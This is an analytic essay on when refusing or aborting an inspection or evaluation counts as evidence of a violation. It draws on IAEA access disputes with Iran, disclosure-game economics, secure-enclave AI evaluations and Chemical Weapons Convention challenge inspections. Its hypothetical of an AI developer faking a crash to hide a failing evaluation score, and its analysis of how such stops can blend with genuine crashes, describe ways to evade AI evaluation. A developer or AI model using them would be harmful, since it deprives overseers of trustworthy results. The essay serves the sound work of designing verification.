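# Refusing, leaving or crashing out of an inspection: when it counts as evidence of a violation

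## What does it mean to treat a refusal as evidence?

Verification lets each party to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. In arms control, the check is usually an inspection, in which officials visit a site, count or sample what they find, and report. In artificial intelligence, it is usually an evaluation, in which outsiders give a model questions or tasks to learn whether it has some dangerous ability. Either kind of check can end without a result, and the other parties then have to decide how to interpret that.

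Since June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026). As a second, imaginary case, suppose two rival AI developers agree to a joint test of one company's model on a machine that company controls, and the company switches the machine off a few minutes before the score is due. Most people's first thought in both cases, that somebody had something to hide, may be right, but it combines several different claims.

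### Refusal, withdrawal, crash and abort

*Refusal* means denying inspectors or evaluators access that an agreement entitles them to. A state that turns away visitors who had no right to come has therefore not refused. *Withdrawal* means leaving after having joined. A party can withdraw from a single inspection, a single evaluation or the whole agreement, so the term needs a qualifier each time. A *crash* is an unintended technical failure that ends a test, such as a power cut or a software fault.

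An *abort* is any end to an evaluation before its result comes out, whatever the cause. The word covers only what outsiders can see, which is that no score arrived. A crash is one possible explanation. Another is a *strategic abort*, where a party stops the test because the result is bad or because it expects a bad one. (Economists' theory of disclosure deals with how much an audience can read into that kind of silence.)

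### Three conclusions

The mildest conclusion from a refusal is that the party committed a *procedural breach*, a violation of its duty to cooperate with verification. Inspectors may also issue an *unable-to-verify finding*, a formal statement that they cannot confirm compliance, which leaves open whether the party broke the main rule. The gravest conclusion is that the party committed a *substantive violation*, meaning it did break the main rule, for example by holding banned weapons or exceeding a limit on AI models. An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that something is true because a party withheld or destroyed the evidence about it.

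The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, has found that Iran violated its safeguards agreement, the contract under which the Agency inspects, but has not found that Iran diverted nuclear material to a weapon. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, the Board adopted the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared sites constituted non-compliance, and that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board repeated both points a year later in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and also complained that Iran had not given the access needed to verify uranium it had previously declared.

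There is little doubt about the procedural breach, since inspectors wanted to come in and Iran did not let them. Iran disputes whether the refusal is excused. It told the Agency that talks on resuming inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens its nuclear facilities, and it promised to return to full cooperation once conditions permit. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, calls access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), and the Board holds that Iran cannot suspend the agreement on its own. A lawyer could argue either side of this dispute without knowing what is under the rubble.

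It is much harder to say what lies under the rubble. The Agency has not been able to verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% considered weapons-grade. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the Agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Either of two motives would explain why Iran is keeping inspectors out. It may be concealing a diversion, or it may be keeping the whereabouts of its uranium from two governments that have bombed it. Iran complained to the Agency that one of them now offers up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

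In March 2026 Grossi said that there had been "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb", as Mammadov (2026) reported in *No evidence of Iran building nuclear bomb*, but in the same statement he called the refusal of full access a cause for serious concern. Asked on another occasion whether the Agency had seen signs that Iran was close to making a weapon, he replied that it "cannot have evidence" without access to places and answers to its questions, according to Israel National News. The lack of evidence therefore clears Iran of less than it seems to, because inspectors without access would find none whether or not it existed.

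The Board had other grounds for suspicion. In the 2025 resolution it cited undeclared nuclear material at three locations and "extensive sanitization", meaning that Iran had cleaned up sites. Those facts are some evidence on their own, but anyone who infers a weapons programme from them is relying mostly on what inspectors found when they got access, and only partly on the refusal.

The IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance for refusing to cooperate without deciding whether it diverted nuclear material, according to John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at a Vienna research centre. Carlson (2022) writes in *IAEA safeguards* that it is reasonable to assume such a state may be concealing diversion, but that the refusal itself will probably prevent the Agency from finding out. By frustrating the safeguards agreement, the state has already committed a material breach serious enough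 for a finding of non-compliance, which the Agency's statute obliges the Board to report to the UN Security Council. A state can therefore face the heaviest formal consequence in the system without anyone having established that it was building a bomb, so a headline that reports "non-compliance" can easily mislead readers.

### Presumption and inference

There are two ways to hold a refusal against somebody. One is a legal *presumption of noncompliance*, under which the other parties treat the refuser as a violator unless it shows otherwise, so the burden of proof shifts to the refuser. The other is an inference, a judgement about how probable the violation is given everything known, including the refusal.

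Carlson describes the use of both presumption and inference in nuclear safeguards. When the Agency discovers that a state failed to declare some nuclear material, it starts by presuming that the failure may be part of a plan of diversion, and the state has to satisfy the Agency that it is not. States can do this. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare material or activities, and in both cases the Board took the breaches very seriously but did not find non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failures to factors such as poor training and weak regulators. Where inspectors know that material has been used but cannot tell for what purpose, Carlson wants the Board to rely on inference instead. The Board needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, a standard lawyers call the balance of probabilities, and may not conclude that a purpose is military just because it is unknown.

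A presumption and an inference need different defences. A government could support a presumption against refusers while believing that most of them are innocent, because the rule gives them a strong reason to admit inspectors. That argument about incentives does nothing to support an inference, which is a claim about what is inside the building. Under a presumption, a refuser who stays silent is found in violation even though nobody has learned anything new about the facts.

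### How far a refusal should move suspicion

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an event supports an inference of guilt. It is the probability of the event if the party is guilty divided by its probability if the party is innocent. If 60% of violators and 30% of innocent parties would refuse an inspection, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is 2.

Suppose there are 100 parties, each with a 20% prior probability of being a violator, so that 20 are violators and 80 are innocent. If 60% of violators and 30% of innocent parties refuse inspection, 12 violators and 24 innocent parties refuse. The probability that a party that refuses is a violator is therefore 12 in 36, or 33%. The calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by the ratio of the two refusal rates, which is 2, gives odds of 2 to 4, or a probability of one third.

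The refusal is evidence of a violation, but the refuser is still twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. An inspectorate working on the balance of probabilities could not find against this party on the refusal alone. If it presumed a violation from refusal, it would find against all thirty-six refusers unless they cleared themselves, including the twenty-four who had done nothing worse than refuse. Agreeing to be inspected lowers suspicion even before the inspectors look at anything. Eight violators and fifty-six innocent parties let them in, so the probability that a cooperating party is a violator falls from 20% to 12.5%.

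These percentages are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how often innocent parties refuse. The table varies that rate and keeps the violators' refusal rate at 60%.

| Innocent parties that refuse | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after refusal, from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 39% | 75% | 92% |
| 10% | 6 | 24% | 60% | 86% |
| 30% | 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 60% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

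In the bottom row, innocent and guilty parties refuse equally often, so a refusal provides no information about guilt. With an initial suspicion of 20%, a refusal makes guilt more likely than not only if fewer than 15% of innocent parties would have refused. The behaviour of innocent parties deserves at least as much attention as that of guilty parties, which people tend to focus on when they argue about what a refusal means.

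Repeated refusals are also easy to overcount. If a state turns inspectors away every month for a year, the twelve refusals together are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be, because whatever reason it had in January, innocent or guilty, probably still applied in February.

### Innocent reasons for refusing

Protecting secrets is the most obvious innocent reason to refuse an inspection. Inspectors looking for one kind of weapon may see another that is legal but highly classified. A company that lets outsiders into its systems risks its trade secrets, and for an AI developer the most valuable of these are usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Beers and Toner (2025) acknowledge in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that developers have held back from outside scrutiny because of legitimate worries about security,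 intellectual property and users' privacy. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If their questions leak into a model's training data, a high score no longer means much. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance.

Other reasons for refusing have little to do with what is in the building. A government may refuse on grounds of sovereignty, not wanting to concede that foreigners can enter wherever they like. The site may be dangerous. Those refusing may also suspect that what the inspectors see will reach an adversary, or that the inspectors have already made up their minds.

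A guilty party can give any of these reasons too, so the stated reason is weak evidence by itself. The party's response to an alternative is better evidence. Under *managed access*, inspectors work within agreed limits, such as having unrelated equipment under shrouds, and a party whose only worry is an unrelated secret should be willing to accept that. The nuclear rules treat safety concerns the same way. A state may limit access to a hazardous site, but it must then promptly arrange with the Agency another way for inspectors to do their job. Carlson reserves the phrase "refusal of cooperation" for states that make no good-faith effort to find one. If a party keeps refusing once it has a workable alternative, the case moves up a row or two in the table, because fewer innocent parties would do so.

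### Testing a secret model on secret questions

For AI, the most promising alternative is the *secure enclave*, a hardware-protected environment that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into the chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip makes a fresh key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even someone with physical possession of the machine sees only scrambled data. The chip also produces an *attestation*, a signed record of the software it is running. For each layer of that software, the record contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. Before handing anything over, each rival checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the code it agreed to. One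 side then sends in its model and the other sends in its questions. After both approve the test, the enclave runs it and releases only the agreed result. Each side still has to trust that the chip's maker and the machine's operator are not colluding against it.

Beers and Toner conclude that owners of AI models can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property "as conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. That was optimistic in early 2025, when the trial they described had used only a public model and public questions. It became more plausible in 2026, when Google and outside evaluators ran a test on a proprietary model, though the evaluators had to accept some code they could not inspect. If enclaves become routine, fewer innocent developers will have grounds to refuse a test, so a refusal will be stronger evidence of a violation.

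Enclaves help less in the case of the company that switched off the machine. Trask and colleagues point out that whoever hosts an enclave keeps one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. Attestation lets the rival confirm which software was running, but not why the machine stopped. In the Iranian case, the procedural breach was certain. Here the rival can be certain only that the test verified nothing, because a deliberate shutdown and an accidental crash may look identical to it.

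## When does stopping a test reveal a bad result?

Since about 1980, economists have studied a problem similar to that of the switched-off machine. In their version, a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer notices what the seller leaves out. Under strict conditions, the buyer can work out everything the seller knows from what is left out. One of those conditions fails if a crash is possible.

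### Why silence can give everything away

Suppose five developers run the same safety test and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, where higher is better. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer got which. Each developer can publish its score with proof or keep quiet, and each wants outsiders to think as well of its model as possible.

If nobody publishes, outsiders' best guess about every model is the average score, 50. That is too low for the developers with 90 and 70, so they publish. The three remaining scores average 30, so the developer with 50 now does better by publishing too. That leaves 30 and 10, which average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 has nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It needn't take several rounds, because each developer can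 think it through beforehand and publish straight away.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so his best policy is to tell the whole truth.

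Grossman thought this fairly obvious where many sellers compete, but found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. A joint evaluation is closer to the monopolist's case, because there may be only one model on the machine and no better-scoring competitor to make its owner look bad.

The same year, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, using what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misport any. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is very unfavourable.

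His proof starts from the fact that any salesman can tell the whole truth, so none has to accept less than the truth would earn him. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so their beliefs about quality, summed over all salesmen, equal the sum of the true qualities. If one salesman got more than the truth would earn him, another would have to get less. Since none gets less, each gets exactly what the truth would earn him.

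### What the argument needs

Unravelling requires that parties can prove their results, that disclosing them imposes no burden, that everyone knows the parties have results, and that observers are sceptical. It also requires that every party wants to look as good as possible, which economists often take for granted.

A claim can't be checked if nobody has defined its terms. Grossman's example is a doctor who would like to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" when nobody has said what "best" means. An AI developer that calls its model safe has the same difficulty until both sides agree on a test. Grossman's remedy for unprovable quality was a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can tell when it breaks down, and a promise to pay for breakdowns costs a maker of good cars less than a maker of bad ones. Sceptical buyers therefore treat anything short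 of a full warranty the way they treat an unlabelled box.

Observers may also not have time to take in everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. If a developer publishes its three best scores out of ten, readers should assume that the other seven are no higher than the lowest of the three.

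The assumption that a party wants to look good fails more often than it might seem. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which a party may prefer that observers confuse it with others. It finds a range of outcomes, including partial disclosure and no disclosure, so the classical result need not hold. A state that wants its neighbours to wonder whether it has a weapon is a likely example of such a party. The assumption seems safer for AI developers facing a test for dangerous abilities, although even there a developer might welcome a rumour that its model is frighteningly capable.

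When disclosure has a cost, parties stay silent below some threshold, and the threshold rises with the cost. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia found this in 1983, as Richardson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, disclosure costs a party k on the same scale, and parties with scores below t stay silent. Observers then assume that a silent party has the average score of that group, t/2. A party with a score of exactly t must be indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with t − k, and silence, which leaves it with t/2, so t = 2k. A cost of 0.05 keeps the bottom tenth of parties silent, and a cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, even the best party gains nothing by publishing.

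For an AI developer, the cost might be leaking a trade secret during the test. Silence is still bad news in Verrecchia's model, but observers now infer a range of low scores rather than the worst possible one. Only low scorers stay silent, provided the cost is the same for everyone and everyone knows it.

In later work, which Richardson also summarises, Verrecchia found that the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the party more. A developer therefore loses less by avoiding a vague evaluation than by avoiding an accurate one.

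### When nobody can be sure there is a result

Disclosure costs do not explain every case of withheld information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for one who has no news.

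Milgrom noticed this gap in his own theorem. He pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended Dye's version. In its model, investors are unsure whether a quiet manager is ignorant or hiding something, so managers disclose only part of what they know. Later theorists varied the kind of evidence that parties hold. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails in all of these models when observers are unsure how much evidence a party has and the party cannot prove that it has none.

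If the machine crashes before producing a score, the developer has no score to show and no easy way to prove that none ever existed. Milgrom's argument then no longer works, because some parties get less than they would if the truth were known, and others can get more at their expense.

### An example with two outcomes

Imagine 100 developers, each with one model that either passes or fails a test. Twenty of the models would fail, so the share of failures, p, is 0.2. Accidental crashes end 5% of tests regardless of the model, so the crash rate, c, is 0.05. Each developer sees its result shortly before the outsiders do and can stop the test in a way that looks like a crash.

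Suppose every developer that sees a failing result stops. All 20 failing models then end without a published result: one test crashes by itself and developers stop the other 19. Of the 80 passing models, four crash and the rest publish. Outsiders see 24 aborts, 20 of them from failing models, so an abort means failure with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%.

A failing model always aborts and a passing one aborts 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 20. An abort is therefore very strong evidence of failure, much stronger than any refusal in the earlier table.

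A developer still benefits from stopping a failing test. If the test finishes, outsiders will know that the model failed, whereas if the developer stops it, they will think there is a 17% chance that the model would have passed. The benefit is small, but this example includes no penalty for stopping that could outweigh it. Outsiders are unsure because four developers' passing models crashed. Those four are worse off, since outsiders now think each of them is 83% likely to have had a failing model.

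How strongly an aborted test suggests failure depends on how often tests crash by accident. Suppose 20 of 100 models would fail, and all 20 of their tests are aborted. If only 1% of tests crash by accident, fewer than one passing model is expected to have its test aborted, so an aborted test means failure with probability 96%. If 30% crash, 24 passing models also have their tests aborted, and the probability drops to 45%. That is still more than double the initial 20%, but the model is more likely to be one that would have passed. At a crash rate of 25%, the two outcomes are equally likely. A developer that expects to fail therefore benefits from a reputation for unreliable machines, so outsiders should not take its word for how often they break.

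The 83% figure also holds only if every developer who sees a failing result stops the test. If only half do, because the rest are honest or fear discovery, the probability falls to 72%.

How much an abort reveals depends even more on what the developer knew. A developer that can neither see nor predict the result is as likely to stop a test the model would have passed as one it would have failed. Outsiders should therefore keep their estimate of the chance of a bad result at 20%, even if the abort looks suspicious for other reasons, such as a quarrel the day before. A quarrel can explain why somebody wanted to stop the test without being evidence of how the model would have done.

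Real developers would usually fall between these cases because they can run practice tests privately. Suppose a developer's private test flags 80% of models that would fail the official test and 10% of models that would pass, and the developer stops the official test whenever the model has been flagged. With the same 5% crash rate, there is a 58% chance that a model whose test was aborted would have failed. Hiding the official score from the developer until the end would help less if the developer has a good copy of the test.

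### An example with a range of scores

Most evaluations produce a score rather than a pass or a fail, so a developer must decide how bad a score has to be before hiding it. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. As before, a fraction c of tests crash. Developers whose tests don't crash see their scores and can either release them or fake a crash. Developers care only about what score outsiders believe they have.

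Say that developers withhold every score below a threshold t. Tests without a score come from two groups. The crashes make up a fraction c of all tests, and their true scores would have averaged 1/2. The deliberate stops make up a fraction (1 − c)t, and their scores average t/2. The score that outsiders should expect when none appears is the average over both groups:

[c × 1/2 + (1 − c)t × t/2] / [c + (1 − c)t].

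A developer above this figure does better by publishing, and a developer below it does better by stopping. The threshold must therefore equal the figure itself. Setting the expression equal to t and tidying up gives

(1 − c)t² + 2ct − c = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √c / (1 + √c).

The share of all tests that end without a score, c + (1 − c)t, then simplifies to √c, and a fraction 1 − √c of those tests were stopped deliberately.

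| Honest crash rate (c) | Threshold (t) | Tests ending without a score | Of those, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 30% | 0.35 | 55% | 45% |

At a crash rate of 5%, developers hide every score below 0.18, and 22% of tests end without a score. About four fifths of those endings are deliberate, so even a low rate of genuine crashes lets developers pass off many deliberate stops as accidents. If crashes never happened, the threshold would be zero and Grossman's result would hold.

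In this simple model, the share of tests that end without a score is the square root of the crash rate. Cutting the crash rate from 5% to 1% prevents four crashes in every hundred tests. It also lowers the number of deliberate stops from about 17 to 9, because concealers have fewer genuine accidents to hide among. That is about two fewer deliberate stops for every crash prevented. Eliminating unscored tests altogether is hard, since even one crash in a thousand tests leaves 3% of them without a score.

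The example is a special case of an equation that Jung and Kwon derived for any spread of values. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set it out in a convenient form. Write m for the average value and q for the chance that the party has information, which here is 1 − c. The threshold then satisfies

(1 − q)(m − t) = q × H(t),

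where H(t) is the average amount by which values fall short of t, counting values above t as zero. For evenly spread scores m is 1/2 and H(t) is t²/2, which gives the same quadratic as before.

The left side of the equation is the reputation that victims of honest crashes lose because outsiders rate them at t when they deserve the average. The right side is the reputation that concealers gain because outsiders rate them at t when they deserve less. The loss and the gain are equal, and at a crash rate of 5% each is about 0.016 per test.

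Gietzmann and Ostaszewski add that outsiders expect a lower score from a test with no reported score at the equilibrium threshold than at any other. They would expect about 0.20 if developers hid only scores below 0.10, and about the same if developers hid everything below 0.30. At the equilibrium threshold they expect 0.18. Developers whose tests really crashed could hardly be judged more harshly, and they have the strongest interest in some way of proving that a crash was genuine.

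The same calculation applies to a developer that has only a rough idea of its score. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski show that a party's own estimate can replace the true value, as long as a more favorable signal leads to a more favorable estimate. A developer with no information estimates 1/2 regardless of its model, so it has nothing to hide and its aborts belong in the innocent group.

A developer that conceals a result can also give itself away later. Jung and Kwon noticed that investors can sometimes tell that a manager was withholding information, when bad news reaches them by another route and the manager then responds with information showing that things are not as bad as they fear. In the example with a 5% crash rate, a developer with a score of 0.12 keeps quiet while outsiders assume 0.18. If a leak persuades them that the model would score only 0.05, the developer will want to reveal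 its 0.12. But if that score is dated before the supposed crash, revealing it proves that the developer had the result all along. Outsiders should therefore keep asking about an aborted test after the first explanations.

Disclosure costs and doubts about whether a result exists often occur together. A developer may fear for its secrets and also have an unreliable machine, and outsiders may not know how much it fears for the secrets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines both problems in one model by giving each party a private cost of disclosure that observers can only guess at. Parties disclose more when these costs are lower and when observers are less certain about the thing being disclosed. When the costs are already low, however, extra uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. An evaluator who lowers the cost of being tested therefore gains more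 if everyone can see that it is low. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, contrary to the impression Verrecchia's result can leave. Unravelling can still occur when extreme outcomes are common enough or when the cost varies.

### Do people read silence as bad news?

All these calculations assume that observers think about the party's motives, know the crash rate, and combine the two correctly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory whether people reason correctly even in the easy case, with no crashes and no costs.

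One player, the sender, learns a secret number between 1 and 5 and can reveal it or say nothing, but cannot lie. The other player, the receiver, guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is. Everyone knows that the sender has a number, so unravelling should be complete. A sender with any number above 1 should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3.

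Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling began but was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed, which let them find out who was making the mistake. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond. Those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were right that withholding would benefit them. The receivers made the mistake, because many were not sceptical enough about numbers they did not see, both in their guesses and in their stated beliefs.

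This held without repeated feedback, a qualification that matters a great deal for treaties and AI evaluations. A player in a laboratory can learn after each round what a silent player was hiding. Governments see few aborted inspections and may wait years to learn why one was stopped, if they ever do. But unlike students in an experiment, they have analysts whose job is to think about motives, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

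Outside the laboratory, the economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the change, makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while most fattier dressings had no label and varied widely in fat content. Under full unravelling, shoppers would have learned nothing from the new labels, but the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry them. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films that distributors had withheld from critics before release, usually because the films were poor. These films earned more at the box office than expected for their quality, apparently because some filmgoers did not take the missing reviews as a warning.

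Neither case is a good test of whether observers are gullible. Printing a label costs something, and a maker of fatty dressing may have thought that its customers did not care. The model of Bertomeu and colleagues also seems to describe real disclosure decisions, and it explains missing information by private costs while assuming that every observer reasons correctly. The laboratory result is stronger evidence because people still withheld information after Jin and colleagues had removed the costs and the doubt.

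Many more developers hide their scores when outsiders are even partly credulous. If scores are evenly spread and no tests crash, partly credulous outsiders might settle on a figure midway between the correct inference from silence and the overall average of 1/2. The threshold below which developers hide their scores then solves t = t/4 + 1/4, which gives 1/3. A third of developers would hide their scores even though everyone knew the scores existed. If genuine crashes affect 5% of tests, the threshold rises to 0.36, and 39% of tests have no score, compared with 22% when outsiders infer correctly. Outsiders would credit the silent developers with an average score of 0.36, when the true average was 0.22.

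## What happens if a state refuses a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997. It allows any member to demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to any site in any other member's territory. Article IX, which governs these inspections, contains no presumption that a member that refuses one is violating the treaty. Such a presumption could spare governments from having to decide what a refusal means.

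The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* contains two duties. Paragraph 10 requires every member to permit a challenge inspection, and paragraph 11 gives the inspected state the "right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. A state that turns the inspectors away breaks both, so there is little doubt about the procedural breach. Paragraph 11 comes close to shifting the burden of proof, but it requires only an effort, so a state's failure to make one leaves open whether it also has chemical weapons.

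Article IX uses the word "refusal" only once, about a minor matter. The accusing state may ask to send an observer with the inspectors, and if the inspected state refuses that person, the final report must record the refusal.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives the US government's interpretation that the duty in paragraph 10 is unconditional. A state has no right to refuse an inspection, whereas the treaty on conventional forces in Europe does allow refusal. The analysis also says that the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the Convention, gets no special power to determine noncompliance. Some developing countries had wanted an international body to decide whether a violation had occurred, while the United States and others wanted each state to judge for itself. The negotiators compromised on wording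 that has the Council "address any concerns". If the US interpretation is right, a refusal is illegal, but no institution has the authority to declare on behalf of all states what it proves.

### The timetable

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A Director-General runs its staff of inspectors, the Executive Council supervises them, and a Conference of all the members oversees the Council and the staff. A state that suspects a violation sends its inspection request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time.

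The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 members, which means 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, but the threshold stays at 31. If both sit on the Council, nine other members can therefore keep it from stopping the inspection by voting no, abstaining or being absent. The rule is much closer to automatic inspection than to Council approval, but according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it was another compromise, between developing countries that feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether inspections should take place, and governments that wanted inspections to be automatic.

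The rest of the clock runs from the moment the team lands at the agreed airport or other point of entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets these limits for a site that the state has never declared:

| Hours from arrival | Latest time for this step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The Director-General gives the inspected state the request and the location |
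| 12 | The state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state proposes another perimeter if it rejects the one requested |
| 36 | The state finishes transporting the team to the site |
| 108 | The state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, if access began at hour 108 and the state grants no extension |

The last figure includes the 84 hours that the inspection itself may last. Inspectors get access much faster at most declared sites, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and can enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

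Much of the waiting is for talks about the perimeter, the boundary of the area under inspection. The accuser draws one on a map, and the inspected state may propose another, which must include the whole of the requested area. This rules out the much narrower perimeter that Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expected Syria to propose to limit the search. A wider perimeter can be just as obstructive, because it may keep inspectors far from the suspect buildings while the talks drag on, or include dozens of other buildings. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's version becomes final, but the state must still grant access inside the accuser's perimeter by hour 108.

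A state can therefore take 120 hours between the first notice and the opening of the gate without breaking any rule, which is a long time to clean a laboratory. Meanwhile, the inspectors photograph and log the traffic, may check departing vehicles within limits, and can take air, soil and effluent samples in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They may not inspect people leaving the site or their private cars, so an employee could carry out production records in a pocket, though a violator would find it hard to drive a load of shells past the team.

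The inspectors' final report must contain both their factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the state granted and how far this enabled them to do their job. That assessment is the Convention's nearest equivalent to an unable-to-verify finding. It goes to every member, so a state that admits a team and then obstructs it can't rely on the report showing only that the team found nothing.

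### What a state must offer when it hides something

In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then the American vice president, presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva that would have required states to open suspect government sites to inspection anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal. Critics suspected that Washington made the offer because it expected Moscow to reject it. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in principle, and American officials had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into their own most secret buildings. In 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a less intrusive system.

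Under managed access, the softer arrangement in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for the presence of listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a part of the site. It may also take into account its constitutional limits on searches and its national security, but not to conceal a violation.

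A state that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. If it covers an object or closes a room, it must also make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room is unrelated to the suspicion that prompted the inspection. It might, for example, lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into the room from the doorway.

Managed access protects secrets but makes a clean result weaker evidence of compliance. Under one method, random selective access, inspectors choose for themselves which buildings to enter, up to a given number. Suppose a site has 40 buildings, one of them holds a forbidden stock, and the inspectors may enter 10. They have a 25% chance of finding the stock. If the state has spread it over three buildings, the chance of finding some of it rises to 59%. In the one-building case, a search that finds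 nothing should lower an initial suspicion of 20% only to about 16%.

British officials tested this by running trial inspections at their own government facilities. John Walker of the Foreign Office presented lessons from the trials at a workshop recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). One was that hosts can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that hosts shouldn't be too helpful, because the inspectors grew suspicious and felt they were being led. If the first lesson holds elsewhere, secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing to admit inspectors. However, the trials had willing hosts and small teams. They show that a government can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets, but not that every innocent government would trust the arrangement.

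Partial refusals are also harder to interpret than outright ones. *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003) reports that during routine inspections some states stopped teams from using equipment that the OPCW had approved. Some cited health and safety rules, and others gave no reason. In a challenge inspection, the state and the inspectors might disagree about whether it had shown enough. The Director-General could then take the dispute to the Council, whose members would have to judge how reasonable restrictions such as shrouding were at a site they had never seen.

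Zanders and colleagues note that American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Under the 1998 act by which Congress put the Convention into effect, the president can do so for any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. This is hard to reconcile with the American government's view that the duty to permit inspections is unconditional, and under general treaty law a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

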